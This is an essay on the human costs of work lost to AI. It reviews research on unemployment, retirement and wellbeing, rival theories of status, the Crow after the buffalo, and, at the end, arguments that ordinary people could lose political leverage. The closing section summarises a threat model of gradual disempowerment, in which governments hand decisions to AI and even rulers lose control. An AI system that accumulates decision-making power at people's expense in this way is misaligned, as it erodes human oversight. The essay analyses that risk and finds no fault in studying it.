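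Winning a supervised game still shows that a player is good, however strong the programs are. A proof used to show much the same about its author, because only a capable mathematician could produce one. Now a machine may have produced it, so colleagues have to question the author to find out what she can do.

This explanation will not hold for everyone, because it depends on what people want from the activity. Lee Sedol lost his love of Go because he wanted more from it than to beat other people. Some mathematicians may be happy to study machines' proofs, as the younger Go professionals study machines' moves. Tsimerman loves to come first, as a chess player might, but he now competes with machines as well as people, and no rule keeps the machines out.

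Mathematicians could hold more contests that exclude AI. Teenagers at the International Mathematical Olympiad already solve problems under supervision and still win medals, although AI can now reach medal standard too. Adult scholars in Italy once competed in a similar way. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Fior each set the other thirty problems, and Tartaglia won because he had worked out how to solve cubic equations. Scholars' reputations and teaching posts could depend on such contests, so Tartaglia kept his method secret to use against the next challenger. Mathematicians later began crediting published discoveries instead, which served everyone else much better while only people could make them.

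## What people lose when they stop working

A bookkeeper who loses his job to a machine loses his salary, routine and standing at once, whereas a mathematician whose problem a machine solves first may lose standing but usually keeps the other two. If the bookkeeper then becomes depressed, it is hard to tell whether he misses the money, the activity or the respect. The answer matters because a basic income would replace only the money. Researchers have argued about this since the 1930s, and a few studies have come close to changing one of the three without changing the others.

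### Marienthal and the argument it started

In 1931 and 1932 a team from Vienna, including the psychologist Marie Jahoda and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile mill closed. About three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief. People read less and were less active in politics, even though they had more free time. Borrowing from the village library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging a fee. A researcher who watched the main street from a window saw most of the men stop at least twice as they walked along it. The women, who still had housework to do, mostly kept going. Men who filled in diaries could barely account for their hours.

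Jahoda later argued that people take jobs for the pay but also get five latent benefits: time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity. In her view, unemployment harms people mainly by removing these. The British psychologist David Fryer replied that she had underrated money. People who are short of it cannot plan ahead or act on their plans, and he thought this loss of control caused most of the harm. The Marienthal findings give his view some support. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had a monthly income of about 34 schillings per adult, after adjusting for children, while those classed as apathetic had 19.

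*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by Stephanie Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an Australian study by Creed and Macintyre that compared the two theories. Among the unemployed people in the study, financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also helped predict it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The result for social contact is consistent with European surveys, which find that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family. But Creed and Macintyre surveyed people only once, and depression can make people feel poorer and less respected than they are.

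### What job loss does to health

Unemployed people have worse mental health on average than people with jobs. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared the two groups at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. The gap was wider in countries with weak unemployment protection, as Fryer would expect.

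Some of the difference exists before anyone loses a job, since depressed people are more likely to be fired and less likely to be hired. Studies of plant closures avoid this problem, because everyone at the plant loses their job regardless of their mental health. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* reviews a Danish study of closures in which workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later. They died more often from suicide, alcohol-related disease and traffic accidents. Denmark's generous income support did not prevent this harm, although it replaced only part of most workers' wages.

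Money still matters a great deal. In another study, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, where the state gave more help. Different attitudes toward work may also explain some of the gap, but researchers who compared American states found that more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of joblessness on suicide risk. A basic income would probably prevent much of the harm that unemployment does now, at least in countries like the United States.

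### When the unemployed become retired

The best evidence on lost standing comes from people who went from unemployment into retirement. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) uses a German survey that interviews the same people every year. It compares 696 people who retired after at least two years out of work with about 2,100 who retired from a job. When an unemployed man retires, he has as much free time as before and about the same income, but people no longer expect him to have a job.

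Each year, respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The average for people who retired from a job stayed at 7.2. For the long-term unemployed, it rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired and stayed near that level in later years. After adjusting for changes in health, income and family circumstances, Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed men with no earlier spell of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from jobs. For women, the difference was only 0.03 points, although women who had also been unemployed earlier in life seemed to gain more. We would expect a smaller effect on women if the norm to work weighs more heavily on men.

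Retiring closed about a third of the gap in satisfaction between the two groups. Much of the rest may have little to do with unemployment, since the people who retired from jobs were also healthier, richer and better educated. The three economists later reported in *How retiring makes unemployed happier* on VoxEU that retirement returned people to the satisfaction they had before their last spell of unemployment. They concluded that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

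Fryer could answer that pensioners have more control over their lives, since they no longer have to look for work or satisfy an employment office, and they know the money will keep coming. Hetschko and colleagues partly answer this objection by adjusting for whether people had recently looked for a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* cites a wider European study which found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed the early retirement age, without a significant increase in government payments or social activity. Relief from official pressure may explain some of these gains, but respect, or at least an end to feeling judged, is a more natural explanation for people whose daily lives stayed the same.

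Evidence on mood supports this. *Happiness, Work, and Identity* (2021), by the same three economists, reports that unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with life but leaves their day-to-day feelings mostly unaffected. In an earlier German study, unemployed people felt sadder than employed people while doing the same things, but this was offset by spending less of the day working, which most people do not much enjoy. If the main problem were having nothing to do, their days should have been noticeably worse. They seem to suffer most when they judge their lives as a whole, which people do by other people's standards.

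### Whether it helps when others are out of work too

If unemployment hurts because it breaks a norm, it should hurt less where many people break it. Clark (2001) tested this in *Unemployment As A Social Norm*, using seven years of British survey data, and found that unemployed people felt better if their partner, others in their household or more people in their region were also out of work. The pattern was much stronger for men. People with jobs often felt worse when those around them had none. The people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost a job were also less likely to stay unemployed, so joblessness could last longer if the stigma faded.

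Later studies often measured the gap in wellbeing between people with and without jobs, but that gap can narrow without helping anyone. Suppose people with jobs score 26 on a wellbeing scale in a prosperous town and unemployed people score 20, while in a depressed town the scores are 23 and 19. The gap in the depressed town is four points instead of six, but both groups are worse off. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel found that high regional unemployment made both employed and unemployed German men less satisfied, but affected the unemployed less. They found no such difference among women.

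Other researchers, using much the same German data, found that high regional unemployment did not protect the unemployed. Oesch and Lipps (2013), in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?*, followed people in Germany and Switzerland and concluded that losing a job hurt as much in regions with high unemployment as elsewhere. They also found that people did not get used to unemployment over time. When Adrian Chadi allowed for the differences between eastern and western Germany, he found that high regional unemployment made the unemployed less satisfied.

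People may compare themselves with others in an area smaller than a region, so Howley and Knight (2016), in *The externality cost of neighbour's at work*, used data on more than 32,000 English neighborhoods of about 1,500 people each. Unemployment did much less harm in neighborhoods where many others were out of work. It also did less harm to people who thought of themselves as similar to their neighbors, though this may be because they had more friends nearby. The protective effect of high local unemployment may not last through a crisis. *Well-being and unemployment during the Great Recession*, which followed 15,798 people in Britain from 1998 to 2014, found that it disappeared in areas of high unemployment during the recession. The Danish plant closures also caused more additional deaths where local unemployment was high.

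One likely reason for these contradictions is that high unemployment makes joblessness more normal but also makes another job harder to find. In an economy run by AI, the balance between these effects could depend on how people get their income. If everyone had a secure income, poor job prospects would matter less, and people might benefit from the weaker expectation to work. If incomes depended on the few remaining jobs, the difficulty of finding one could easily outweigh that benefit.

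### Work compared with the same amount of cash

One woman in Marienthal said she missed the factory for more than the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive." Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, quote her to introduce an experiment that separated the effects of a job from the effects of its pay. The Austrian job guarantee trial did not separate them, because people who started work also received more money. Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to a job, to cash of equal value, or to a comparison group that received a small fee for answering surveys.

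The workers walked around part of the camp four times a day and recorded what people were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for two months. The workers' score on an index of psychological wellbeing rose by 0.21 units relative to the comparison group. The cash group's score rose by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, nearly as much as the initial gap between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests. After two months, 66% of them were willing to give up cash payments to keep working for a while without pay.

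This is strong evidence that unemployment hurts people for reasons besides lost income, but weaker evidence about what those reasons are. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that having company or a sense of helping the community explained the benefits, and the workers did not spend the rest of their day differently. The clearest change was that the workers felt more valuable to their families. An earlier version of the study found that the benefits were concentrated among men, as one would expect if men felt more pressure to provide. But the experiment did not vary the job's features separately, so it cannot show that feeling more valuable caused the improvement.

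The refugees may also have had unusually strong reasons to want something to do. They could not legally work, they spent about eight hours a day on leisure, including napping and sitting idle, and 78% met the threshold for depression. A person with a computer, a garden and a chess club might gain much less from a part-time clerical job.

### Lottery winners and cash trials

Lottery winners, by contrast, get money without losing their jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* reviews several American and Swedish studies in which 85% to 89% of winners kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one American study, where the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or work shorter hours. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was a central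 part of who they were, and older winners were more likely to retire.

These people evidently wanted something from their jobs besides money, but we can't tell from their choice whether they would have missed the routine, the company or the respect. They also lived among people with jobs, so if they had quit, they might have had nobody to spend time with during the workday.

Cash trials test a smaller change. In the largest American trial, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The people who got $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week on average and had more leisure. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has paid about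 75 cents a day to every adult in some villages, and has promised some of those villages 12 years of payments. Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that people there were not working less overall, though many had left wage work to run small businesses.

For two years from 2017, Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about as much as the basic unemployment benefit, but did not require them to look for work and let them keep the money if they found a job. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for people on ordinary benefits. Most recipients were getting little extra money, so the difference may have come from having more control, as Fryer would predict, or from no longer having to prove that they deserved help. But fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey, and an even smaller share of the comparison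 group did, so those who replied may have been unusual.

None of these trials shows what happens when a basic income replaces work. The American and Kenyan recipients mostly kept working, and all of them lived in economies where people still needed to work.

### Choosing to stop

The experience of retirees suggests that people can live well without a job. In American surveys, more than 90% of retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that wellbeing barely changed for about 70%, fell and then recovered for another 25%, and improved for about 5%, many of whom had been unhappy at work. None of the groups it identified had a lasting decline, but the study included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring.

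The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel that somebody or something forced them to retire report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to stop, even when researchers adjust for income and earlier health. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* therefore puts choice first among the factors that determine how well people do without work. It also stresses whether people have other activities that supply the latent benefits, such as hobbies or volunteering, and whether the society around them expects adults to work and supports those who do not. A combined analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment harmed wellbeing more in countries with a stronger norm to work.

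Choice is probably important, but it is hard to separate from standing. Someone who retires when she planned to can say she decided it was time, but someone who was pushed out has to explain why nobody wanted her. The case of the unemployed Germans doesn't fit well with the view that choice matters most. The rules required many of them to take a pension as soon as they qualified, and Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that satisfaction rose even more among people whose retirement came from outside circumstances. An imposed change can evidently help if it moves people from a despised position to a respectable one.

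Retirement can weaken people's memory and other mental abilities. Rohwedder and Willis compared the United States and European countries with different pension rules, and found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests where the rules encouraged earlier retirement. These countries differ in other ways, but researchers have since found similar effects within the United States and Britain. Men's abilities tend to decline more than women's. Abilities probably decline because many jobs require people to remember things and solve problems, and some retirees stop doing so. This loss may not make retirees unhappy, so asking them how satisfied they are would not reveal it.

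The review barely addresses basic income directly. It leaves out the cash trials because most participants still needed to work, but still concludes that cash alone would fall well short. That is a reasonable inference from the evidence on refugees and lottery winners, but nobody has tested it on a population with secure incomes and few jobs.

### What workers say they would miss

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a June and July survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers rated the importance of pay and benefits, purpose and learning, community, and "social status or recognition from others." Jacobs then sorted 6,224 of them by what they valued most. He also asked how large a guaranteed income they would need to quit, starting at 60% of their current salary and going up to 120%, and what they would do if they lost their job but had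 a basic income.

| What they value most | Share of workers | Median share of salary needed to quit | Refused even 120% | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

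About three-quarters of workers said they would quit if they were still paid their full salary, while a fifth said they would refuse to quit even for 120% of it. Low earners were about as likely to refuse as high earners. Among those who valued pay most, 79% said they would spend time on leisure, rest or travel.

These answers to a hypothetical question conflict with what lottery winners do. Many winners' prizes were too small to live on for life, but those who kept working after winning millions could have afforded to stop. Perhaps people underestimate what their jobs do for them, as Korinek and Juelfs suspected.

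The status group is also less distinct than the table suggests. Nearly a third of the classified workers gave their top rating to more than one kind of reward, and Jacobs grouped them by whichever of those rewards the fewest people had rated that highly. Someone who cared equally about pay and recognition could therefore count as status-driven. The group ranged from about 10% of workers in Britain and the United States to 22% in Denmark and 27% in India, where the online sample was mostly urban and well educated.

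### Why status-driven workers asked for the least

It is surprising that people who work for status would give up their jobs most cheaply. Jacobs's model helps explain it. The income a worker needs in order to quit is

T = M + (N₁ − N₀)/α,

where M is the salary, N₁ is the value of the job's other rewards, N₀ is the value of similar rewards the worker expects after quitting, and α is the value of an extra dollar. What matters is how much more of these rewards the job provides than the worker could get elsewhere.

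Suppose a sales manager earns $60,000 a year and would pay $8,000 a year for the recognition his job brings. If he expects no recognition after quitting, he will want a guaranteed income of $68,000 a year to quit. But if he thinks a guaranteed income would let him start a company and win recognition worth $20,000 a year to him, he will quit for $48,000, even though he cares about status as much as before. A teacher who finds her purpose in a particular classroom has less reason to expect that she will find an equally good source of purpose elsewhere.

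The survey fits this account fairly well. Status-driven workers were the most confident they could find an equally good job, and the most likely to say they would look for one or start a business. But the difference in plans is much smaller once Jacobs adjusts for age, income, occupation and country, at 49% for the status group and 47% for those who valued purpose or community. He concludes that plans for other work explain only part of the result, and that status-driven workers also seem less attached to their present jobs.

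Their low price would therefore be a poor guide to an economy with few jobs. If AI ran companies better than the sales manager could, and other employers had stopped hiring, he could no longer expect to regain his status through work. By the same formula, he would then ask for $68,000. The people who seem easiest to buy out today could be among the hardest to compensate, unless they could rise in some other ranking.

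### Where few people have jobs

Almost all this evidence comes from societies where most adults work or expect to. How far it applies elsewhere depends on which loss causes the harm. Losing income would hurt people in any economy, but a rich government could replace the money. Losing mental activity should also do harm, even when most other people have stopped working too. The effect of losing status is the hardest to predict because it depends on what other people expect.

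Those expectations are still strong. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that 64% of American workers consider paid work extremely or very important to their identity, and 81% to their role in their family. If AI displaced people gradually, the first to lose their jobs would face these expectations at nearly full strength. The studies of local unemployment suggest that the expectations may weaken as more people lose their jobs. But those studies compare places where most adults still work, so they are not a sound basis for predicting what would happen in a country where 80% do not.

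Marienthal and the refugee camp suggest that being without work can still hurt where few people have jobs. Most of Marienthal's workers lost their jobs together, but the villagers took no comfort in being in the same position. In the camp, only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month, and a small clerical job still improved people's lives. The scarcity of jobs might even have made this one more impressive to their families. But both communities were poor, and both had learned to respect work in a society that depended on it. People who grew up with secure incomes and no expectation of a job might feel quite differently.

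The evidence from unemployed Germans is more encouraging, because they felt better within about a year once people stopped expecting them to work. This gives some support to Korinek and Juelfs's hope that humanity could come to see itself as retired. But the Germans became pensioners at around sixty, when their neighbors expected people to stop working, and nobody knows whether a pension would bring the same relief to a twenty-five-year-old.

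## Whether enough people can hold high standing at once

The workers who cared most about status asked for the least money to quit, perhaps because they expected to win respect elsewhere. If most jobs disappeared, millions of people would seek that respect at once, and they cannot all rank above one another. Some writers conclude that status is zero-sum and that ending work would only shift the competition to other activities. Others think people can sort themselves into many separate rankings and that most could rank high in at least one.

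### Whether status is zero-sum

The economist David Friedman drew the hopeful view, that many people can hold high standing at once, from his student days at Harvard. In *The Economics of Status*, he recalls that the students who loved drama believed they were the most important people there and everyone else was their audience, while the students who loved politics were just as sure of their own importance. An essay from the Cato Institute describes a high school where the athletes, skaters, computer nerds and drama kids each thought their own clique was the coolest.

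*Fragmented status doesn't help*, a reply to Friedman on Overcoming Bias, objects that status is about what other people think, and that his argument only lets people choose whose opinion to care about. *The Economics of Social Status*, on Melting Asphalt, accepts that someone can rank low at work and high at church, but holds that the total amount of influence is limited.

Suppose Ana is the best chess player among ten friends and the worst gardener, while Ben is the best gardener and the worst at chess. If everyone gives the two pursuits equal weight, Ana and Ben are both average, and the second ranking hasn't helped them. If Ana cares mainly about chess and Ben about gardening, both can feel they are doing well. Whether more rankings help therefore depends largely on whether people can weight them differently. The others defer to Ana at the chessboard, so her standing is more than her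 own opinion of herself, but it lasts only as long as weaker players keep playing.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought the best hope for self-esteem was for people to differ in which traits and abilities they value most. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a man in an isolated village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150. His neighbors can sink only one, so he thinks he is very good until the professional star Jerry West arrives. Nozick concluded that people take pride in what sets them apart, which is why few adults today are proud of being able to read. If a society made everyone equally rich, people would compare their looks or intelligence instead. With fewer ways to compare themselves, more people would do badly on all of them, and envy might get worse.

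Work gives people thousands of ways to be good at something, so by Nozick's reasoning, losing it could intensify competition for status in the activities that remain. He wanted a society with no agreed list of what matters, where each person could find something they did well and that some others valued. He doubted that a government campaign could create such a society, because helping with the campaign would become the thing everyone admired.

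Nozick's ideal was a society of voluntary communities that anyone could leave. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought people were too different for one ideal pattern to suit everyone. Nobody could remain a tyrant in such a society, because his subjects would start a new community without him. Someone who wanted admirers would likewise have to give them a reason to stay. A community would also not accept a member who took more from the others than he gave them.

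### What keeps people in low places

The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that employers pay people to accept low rank. Suppose two colleagues produce $50 and $30 an hour. Standard economics predicts that they will earn about that much. Friedman explains in *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution* that Frank added a taste for relative income to the usual analysis. The firm might then pay $44 and $36. The more productive worker gives up $6 an hour to rank first, and the other gets an extra $6 for ranking second. Either could move to a firm where everyone was equally productive, but both may prefer this arrangement. Although only one of them can rank first, both are better off because they value rank differently.

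Frank's evidence was that pay within firms varies less than productivity. In Cafe Hayek's *David Henderson on Robert Frank* (2007), the economist David Henderson points out that much of the case rests on these pay scales. Flat pay could have other causes, such as managers' difficulty in measuring what each person produces. The writer Rob Henderson, in *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, adds that the pattern is especially strong in government and nonprofit jobs, which often reward time served. He remembers working harder in the military than some people who outranked him. He had neither the money nor the rank, so Frank's bargain does not explain his pay.

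If Frank is even partly right, wages have been making low rank easier to bear. A chess club doesn't pay its members, so it has to offer its weakest players something else, such as company or free lessons, or lose them to a club where they would rank higher.

### Respect from people one knows

A person might not mind a low place in society if the people around her think well of her. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, *Psychological Science*, 2012) tested this in four studies, comparing the respect people had in groups they knew personally with their income or social class.

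In the first study, 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities, rated how much they admired one another. The researchers combined these ratings with the students' views of their own standing and the number of offices they had held. Students who were one standard deviation higher on this measure scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on wellbeing, which combined life satisfaction and everyday mood. Having a richer family than the rest of the group made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations).

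The second study asked 315 American adults about the three groups that mattered most to them. Respect in those groups again predicted wellbeing better than income and education did, after adjusting for how outgoing people were. In the third, 228 people imagined a ladder and compared themselves with someone at the top or the bottom. Those who thought about a person nobody respected then reported higher wellbeing than those who thought about a person everyone admired, by a little over half a standard deviation. Comparing themselves with the very rich or the very poor had no such effect. The fourth study followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after it. Those who gained respect in the move to a new workplace also tended to become happier, with an effect of 0.22 standard deviations.

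Three of the four studies relied entirely on what people said about themselves, and cheerful people may assume that others admire them. The first study used ratings by other members, but its participants were all college students, mostly from fairly comfortable families. The experiment changed how people saw themselves for only a few minutes.

The second study also raises some doubt about whether rank is what people want. Each extra point of respect on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.30 increase in wellbeing. When the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt in their groups, the increase was only 0.09, which could have been due to chance. Anderson and colleagues take this to mean that respect makes people happy by making them feel accepted. If acceptance is what matters, a group can give it to everyone. Participants rated the respect they received at 5.2 out of 7 on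 average, well above the midpoint. Some of that is surely vanity, but a group of friends can also think highly of all its members, even though only one of them can rank first.

### How many people can come first

If everyone shares one ranking, exactly 10% of people are in the top tenth. Now suppose each person belongs to five groups of ten, and a person's rank in one has nothing to do with her rank in the others. Her chance of missing first place is 0.9 in each group, so her chance of missing it in all five is

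0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

About 41% of people therefore come first somewhere. If the same people lead every group they join, the share falls back to 10%.

Real groups should fall between these extremes. The answers in the second study imply a correlation of about 0.35 between a person's standing in one group and their standing in another. At that correlation, if standing follows a bell curve, about 33% of people would come first in at least one group.

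| How well rank in one group predicts rank in another | People who come first in at least one of five groups | First places per person among those people |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 41% | 1.2 |
| As well as in Anderson and colleagues' survey | 33% | 1.5 |
| Perfectly | 10% | 5.0 |

The true overlap could be smaller, since some people may rate themselves highly in every group out of habit.

These figures partly support both sides. Adding groups lets more people come first, as long as different people win. But every group also has a last place, so in the independent case 41% of people also come last in at least one group. The average position stays in the middle however many groups there are. Even with independent ranks, each person would have to join 22 groups of ten before 90% of people came first in at least one, and few people have time for that many.

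For someone with a job, one of the five groups is probably the workplace. Losing that group would cut the share from 41% to 34%, and joining a new club would bring it back to 41%. But unemployed people often withdraw from clubs as well, and with only two groups left the share would be 19%.

### Groups are ranked too

Coming first in a group may not count for much if everyone else looks down on the group. The writer W. David Marx told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that groups compete for status because a high-ranking group raises its members' status. The programmer Jeff Kaufman is more hopeful about small groups in *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (2018). He imagines villages where everyone ranks even the lowest villager above outsiders, so all of them feel near the top. But he concedes that a person who spends his whole social life among folk dancers will still look up to a senator or a movie star.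 He also notes that standing in separate groups does not simply add up, since birdwatchers are unlikely to care how well a fellow birdwatcher dances.

People also find it hard to forget how they compare with everyone else. Third Bit's *Keeping Up With Everybody* (2026) argues that social media makes people with comfortable lives feel inadequate by constantly showing them others who are more attractive or better traveled. This is like the comparison Nozick's villagers face when Jerry West visits, except that it happens every day.

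People can shut some of this out by living mostly within a subculture. In *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, Gwern describes people who reject ordinary life for a subculture partly because it is easier to stand out in a small group. Meaningness, a site about culture and meaning, suggests that a few hundred people is the best size for a social group, because each member can still find a role that the others value. When subcultures split into still smaller groups, these often had too few talented people to keep going. So a society probably can't give everyone high standing just by making its groups smaller.

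Some traits help or hurt a person in every group because, as Ridgeway and Markus (2026) argue in *The Significance of Status*, status beliefs operate throughout society. When a man joins a chess club, his ethnicity and his parents' reputation still affect his standing there. In an earlier study of students, Anderson and other colleagues found that outgoing people and good-looking men had higher status in their groups. The more these traits count, the more often the same people will lead in different groups, and the closer society will come to the bottom row of the table.

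Skill at a job gives people who lack favored traits, such as high birth or good looks, something else to offer. If achievement stopped mattering, those traits could easily take its place, and groups could become as exclusive as Collier fears. Groups can make rules against this, as Benedict did when he ranked monks mainly by when they arrived, but the rules work only if members want to keep them.

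### How attention concentrates on a few

Even a ranking based on merit can reward luck, because people notice whom others already admire. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured this with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds," and people in each world saw only that world's counts.

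In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did among people who chose without seeing the counts. The inequality grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity. Success also became harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown," by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose independently, first in one world and 40th in another. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), false download counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success.

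Downloading a song is a much smaller matter than respecting a person, but Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people see advertising and can talk to one another. If esteem works at all like this, most of the esteem in a large new ranking would go to a few stars, some of whom would be there because of early luck.

But the experiment also supports the case for many rankings. The eight worlds had different hits because people in one could not see what people in another had chosen. Eight chess clubs that seldom met could likewise each have a local hero, but a website that ranked all their members together would have only one. Separate rankings help most when the groups know little about one another's rankings, which is difficult when everybody is online.

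### How long a new ranking takes

New rankings also have to form before they can help anyone. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote about the Crow, buffalo hunters of the northern plains who lost almost everything they ranked one another by. They had given their highest honor to warriors who "counted coups," for example by planting a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books, describes how much of Crow life depended on war. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploit, wives drew honor from their husbands' deeds, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge.

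In the late nineteenth century, the Crow moved onto a reservation where they could no longer fight or hunt buffalo. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said of that time, "After this nothing happened." Lear suggests he meant it almost literally. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but without an enemy this was no longer an act of courage, or even a failed attempt at one.

Taylor contrasts the Crow with a champion soccer player whose sport suddenly shuts down. The player suffers a serious loss, but she can still be a wife, earn money or be active in a church, and she may do well at these things whether or not she was good at soccer. Having several rankings protects her even if soccer was the only one she topped. A bookkeeper replaced by AI is probably more like her than like a Crow warrior. But for most people, a job affects more of life than a sport does, including how they see their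 role in their family.

Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objected that Lear had blurred two kinds of loss. A man whose beloved has died still understands why he loved her, but a man who has fallen out of love may not understand why he ever did. People who remember working for a living would, like the first man, still understand what they had valued. They would go on admiring workers and so might judge themselves by a standard they could no longer meet. Their grandchildren might find that standard strange.

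Plenty Coups drew on old standards to help the Crow find new ones. He told them of a dream foretelling that their way of life would end but that they could survive if they learned by watching others, as the chickadee does. He used the dream to lead them into farming, and he urged the young to go to university. His own war honors probably helped, just as Norwegian managers who took parental leave could make it respectable because they already had rank. Even so, the Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonorable to cooperate with the government.

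The old honors came back slowly and in unexpected forms. During the Second World War a Crow soldier, Joe Medicine Crow, fought a German hand to hand, took his weapon, led a war party and stole horses from SS officers. When he came home, the elders recognized these as the four deeds required of a war chief. The tribe's annual fair also changed. According to Takeshorse in *Crowfair*, it began in 1904 as a way to promote farming and returned after the war with a focus on ancestors and tradition. *Crow Fair Centennial* describes veterans and tribal officials riding in the fair's morning parades.

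More recently, Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, after a year of arguments over how to present her people's history. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups. Lear said in Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that "it took 100 years," but he thought he was watching the idea of counting coups come back to life.

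The century the Crow took to find new honors is a poor forecast for people who lose their jobs to AI, because the Crow were also living under conquest. The treaty of 1868 put them under agents who were supposed to prepare them for "civilized life," and schools and churches were meant to replace their customs. According to EBSCO, the government cut their reservation from 8 million acres to 3 million in three steps between 1882 and 1904. With more freedom and money, they might have found new honors much sooner. Lear also calls his book philosophy rather than history and does not claim to know what Plenty Coups meant.

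The Crow, though, had one advantage over displaced office workers. They remained a community, with elders whose recognition everyone valued. A few thousand former bookkeepers scattered across a city have no such elders to recognize their achievements. They could join a group that gives its own honors, and such groups can form quickly. Wikipedia's editors were awarding one another barnstars within three years of the site's launch, but few outsiders have heard of barnstars even now.

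## Whether people keep political influence when their labor is not needed

A former bookkeeper might become the most admired member of his chess club, but the club cannot stop a government from cutting his basic income. When he had a job, he was one of millions of people whose taxes the government needed and whose strikes it feared. Several writers worry that once AI does the work, ordinary people will lose this leverage over those in power, and that respect will not make up for it.

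### The case for pessimism

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series The Intelligence Curse that governments and companies look after people because people make them money and can threaten their power. A government that relies on taxes wants productive citizens, so it pays for schools, roads and reliable courts. As citizens grow richer and better educated, they can demand more. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, schools would no longer pay for themselves. Machines could also replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, so the government would have less to fear from a revolt. Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse" in rentier states, which rely mainly on income from oil or minerals.

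A small calculation shows the logic. Suppose a ruler cares only about money and staying in power. He will grant a demand if

G < L + pV,

where G is what the demand costs him, L is the revenue he would lose to strikes and unpaid taxes by refusing, V is what staying in power is worth to him, and p is how much a refusal raises his chance of losing it. Say people demand $40 billion a year for schools and hospitals. Refusing would cost him $30 billion in revenue and raise the chance of his overthrow by 10 percentage points, and power is worth $200 billion to him. A refusal then costs $50 billion, so he pays. If machines cut the lost revenue to $2 billion and the added risk to 2 points, a refusal costs him only $6 billion. Respect for the people making the demand helps them only if it raises L or p, for instance by bringing others out to support them.

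The same calculation shows how the argument could fail. If AI made schools and hospitals ten times cheaper, the demand would cost $4 billion, and the ruler would still pay to avoid trouble. Drago and Laine counter in The Intelligence Curse that greed and rivalry between states have no natural stopping point. Even if they are too pessimistic, people could end up comfortable but with little political influence, because AI would not reduce what the ruler gives up by sharing power.

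*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose political influence without anyone intending it. Countries that insisted on human officials and soldiers would fall behind those that did not, so each would hand more decisions to AI. People might still vote while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant. In this scenario, rulers can lose control too. The paper also sees a danger in the usual remedy of having the government provide most people's income, because people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their money.

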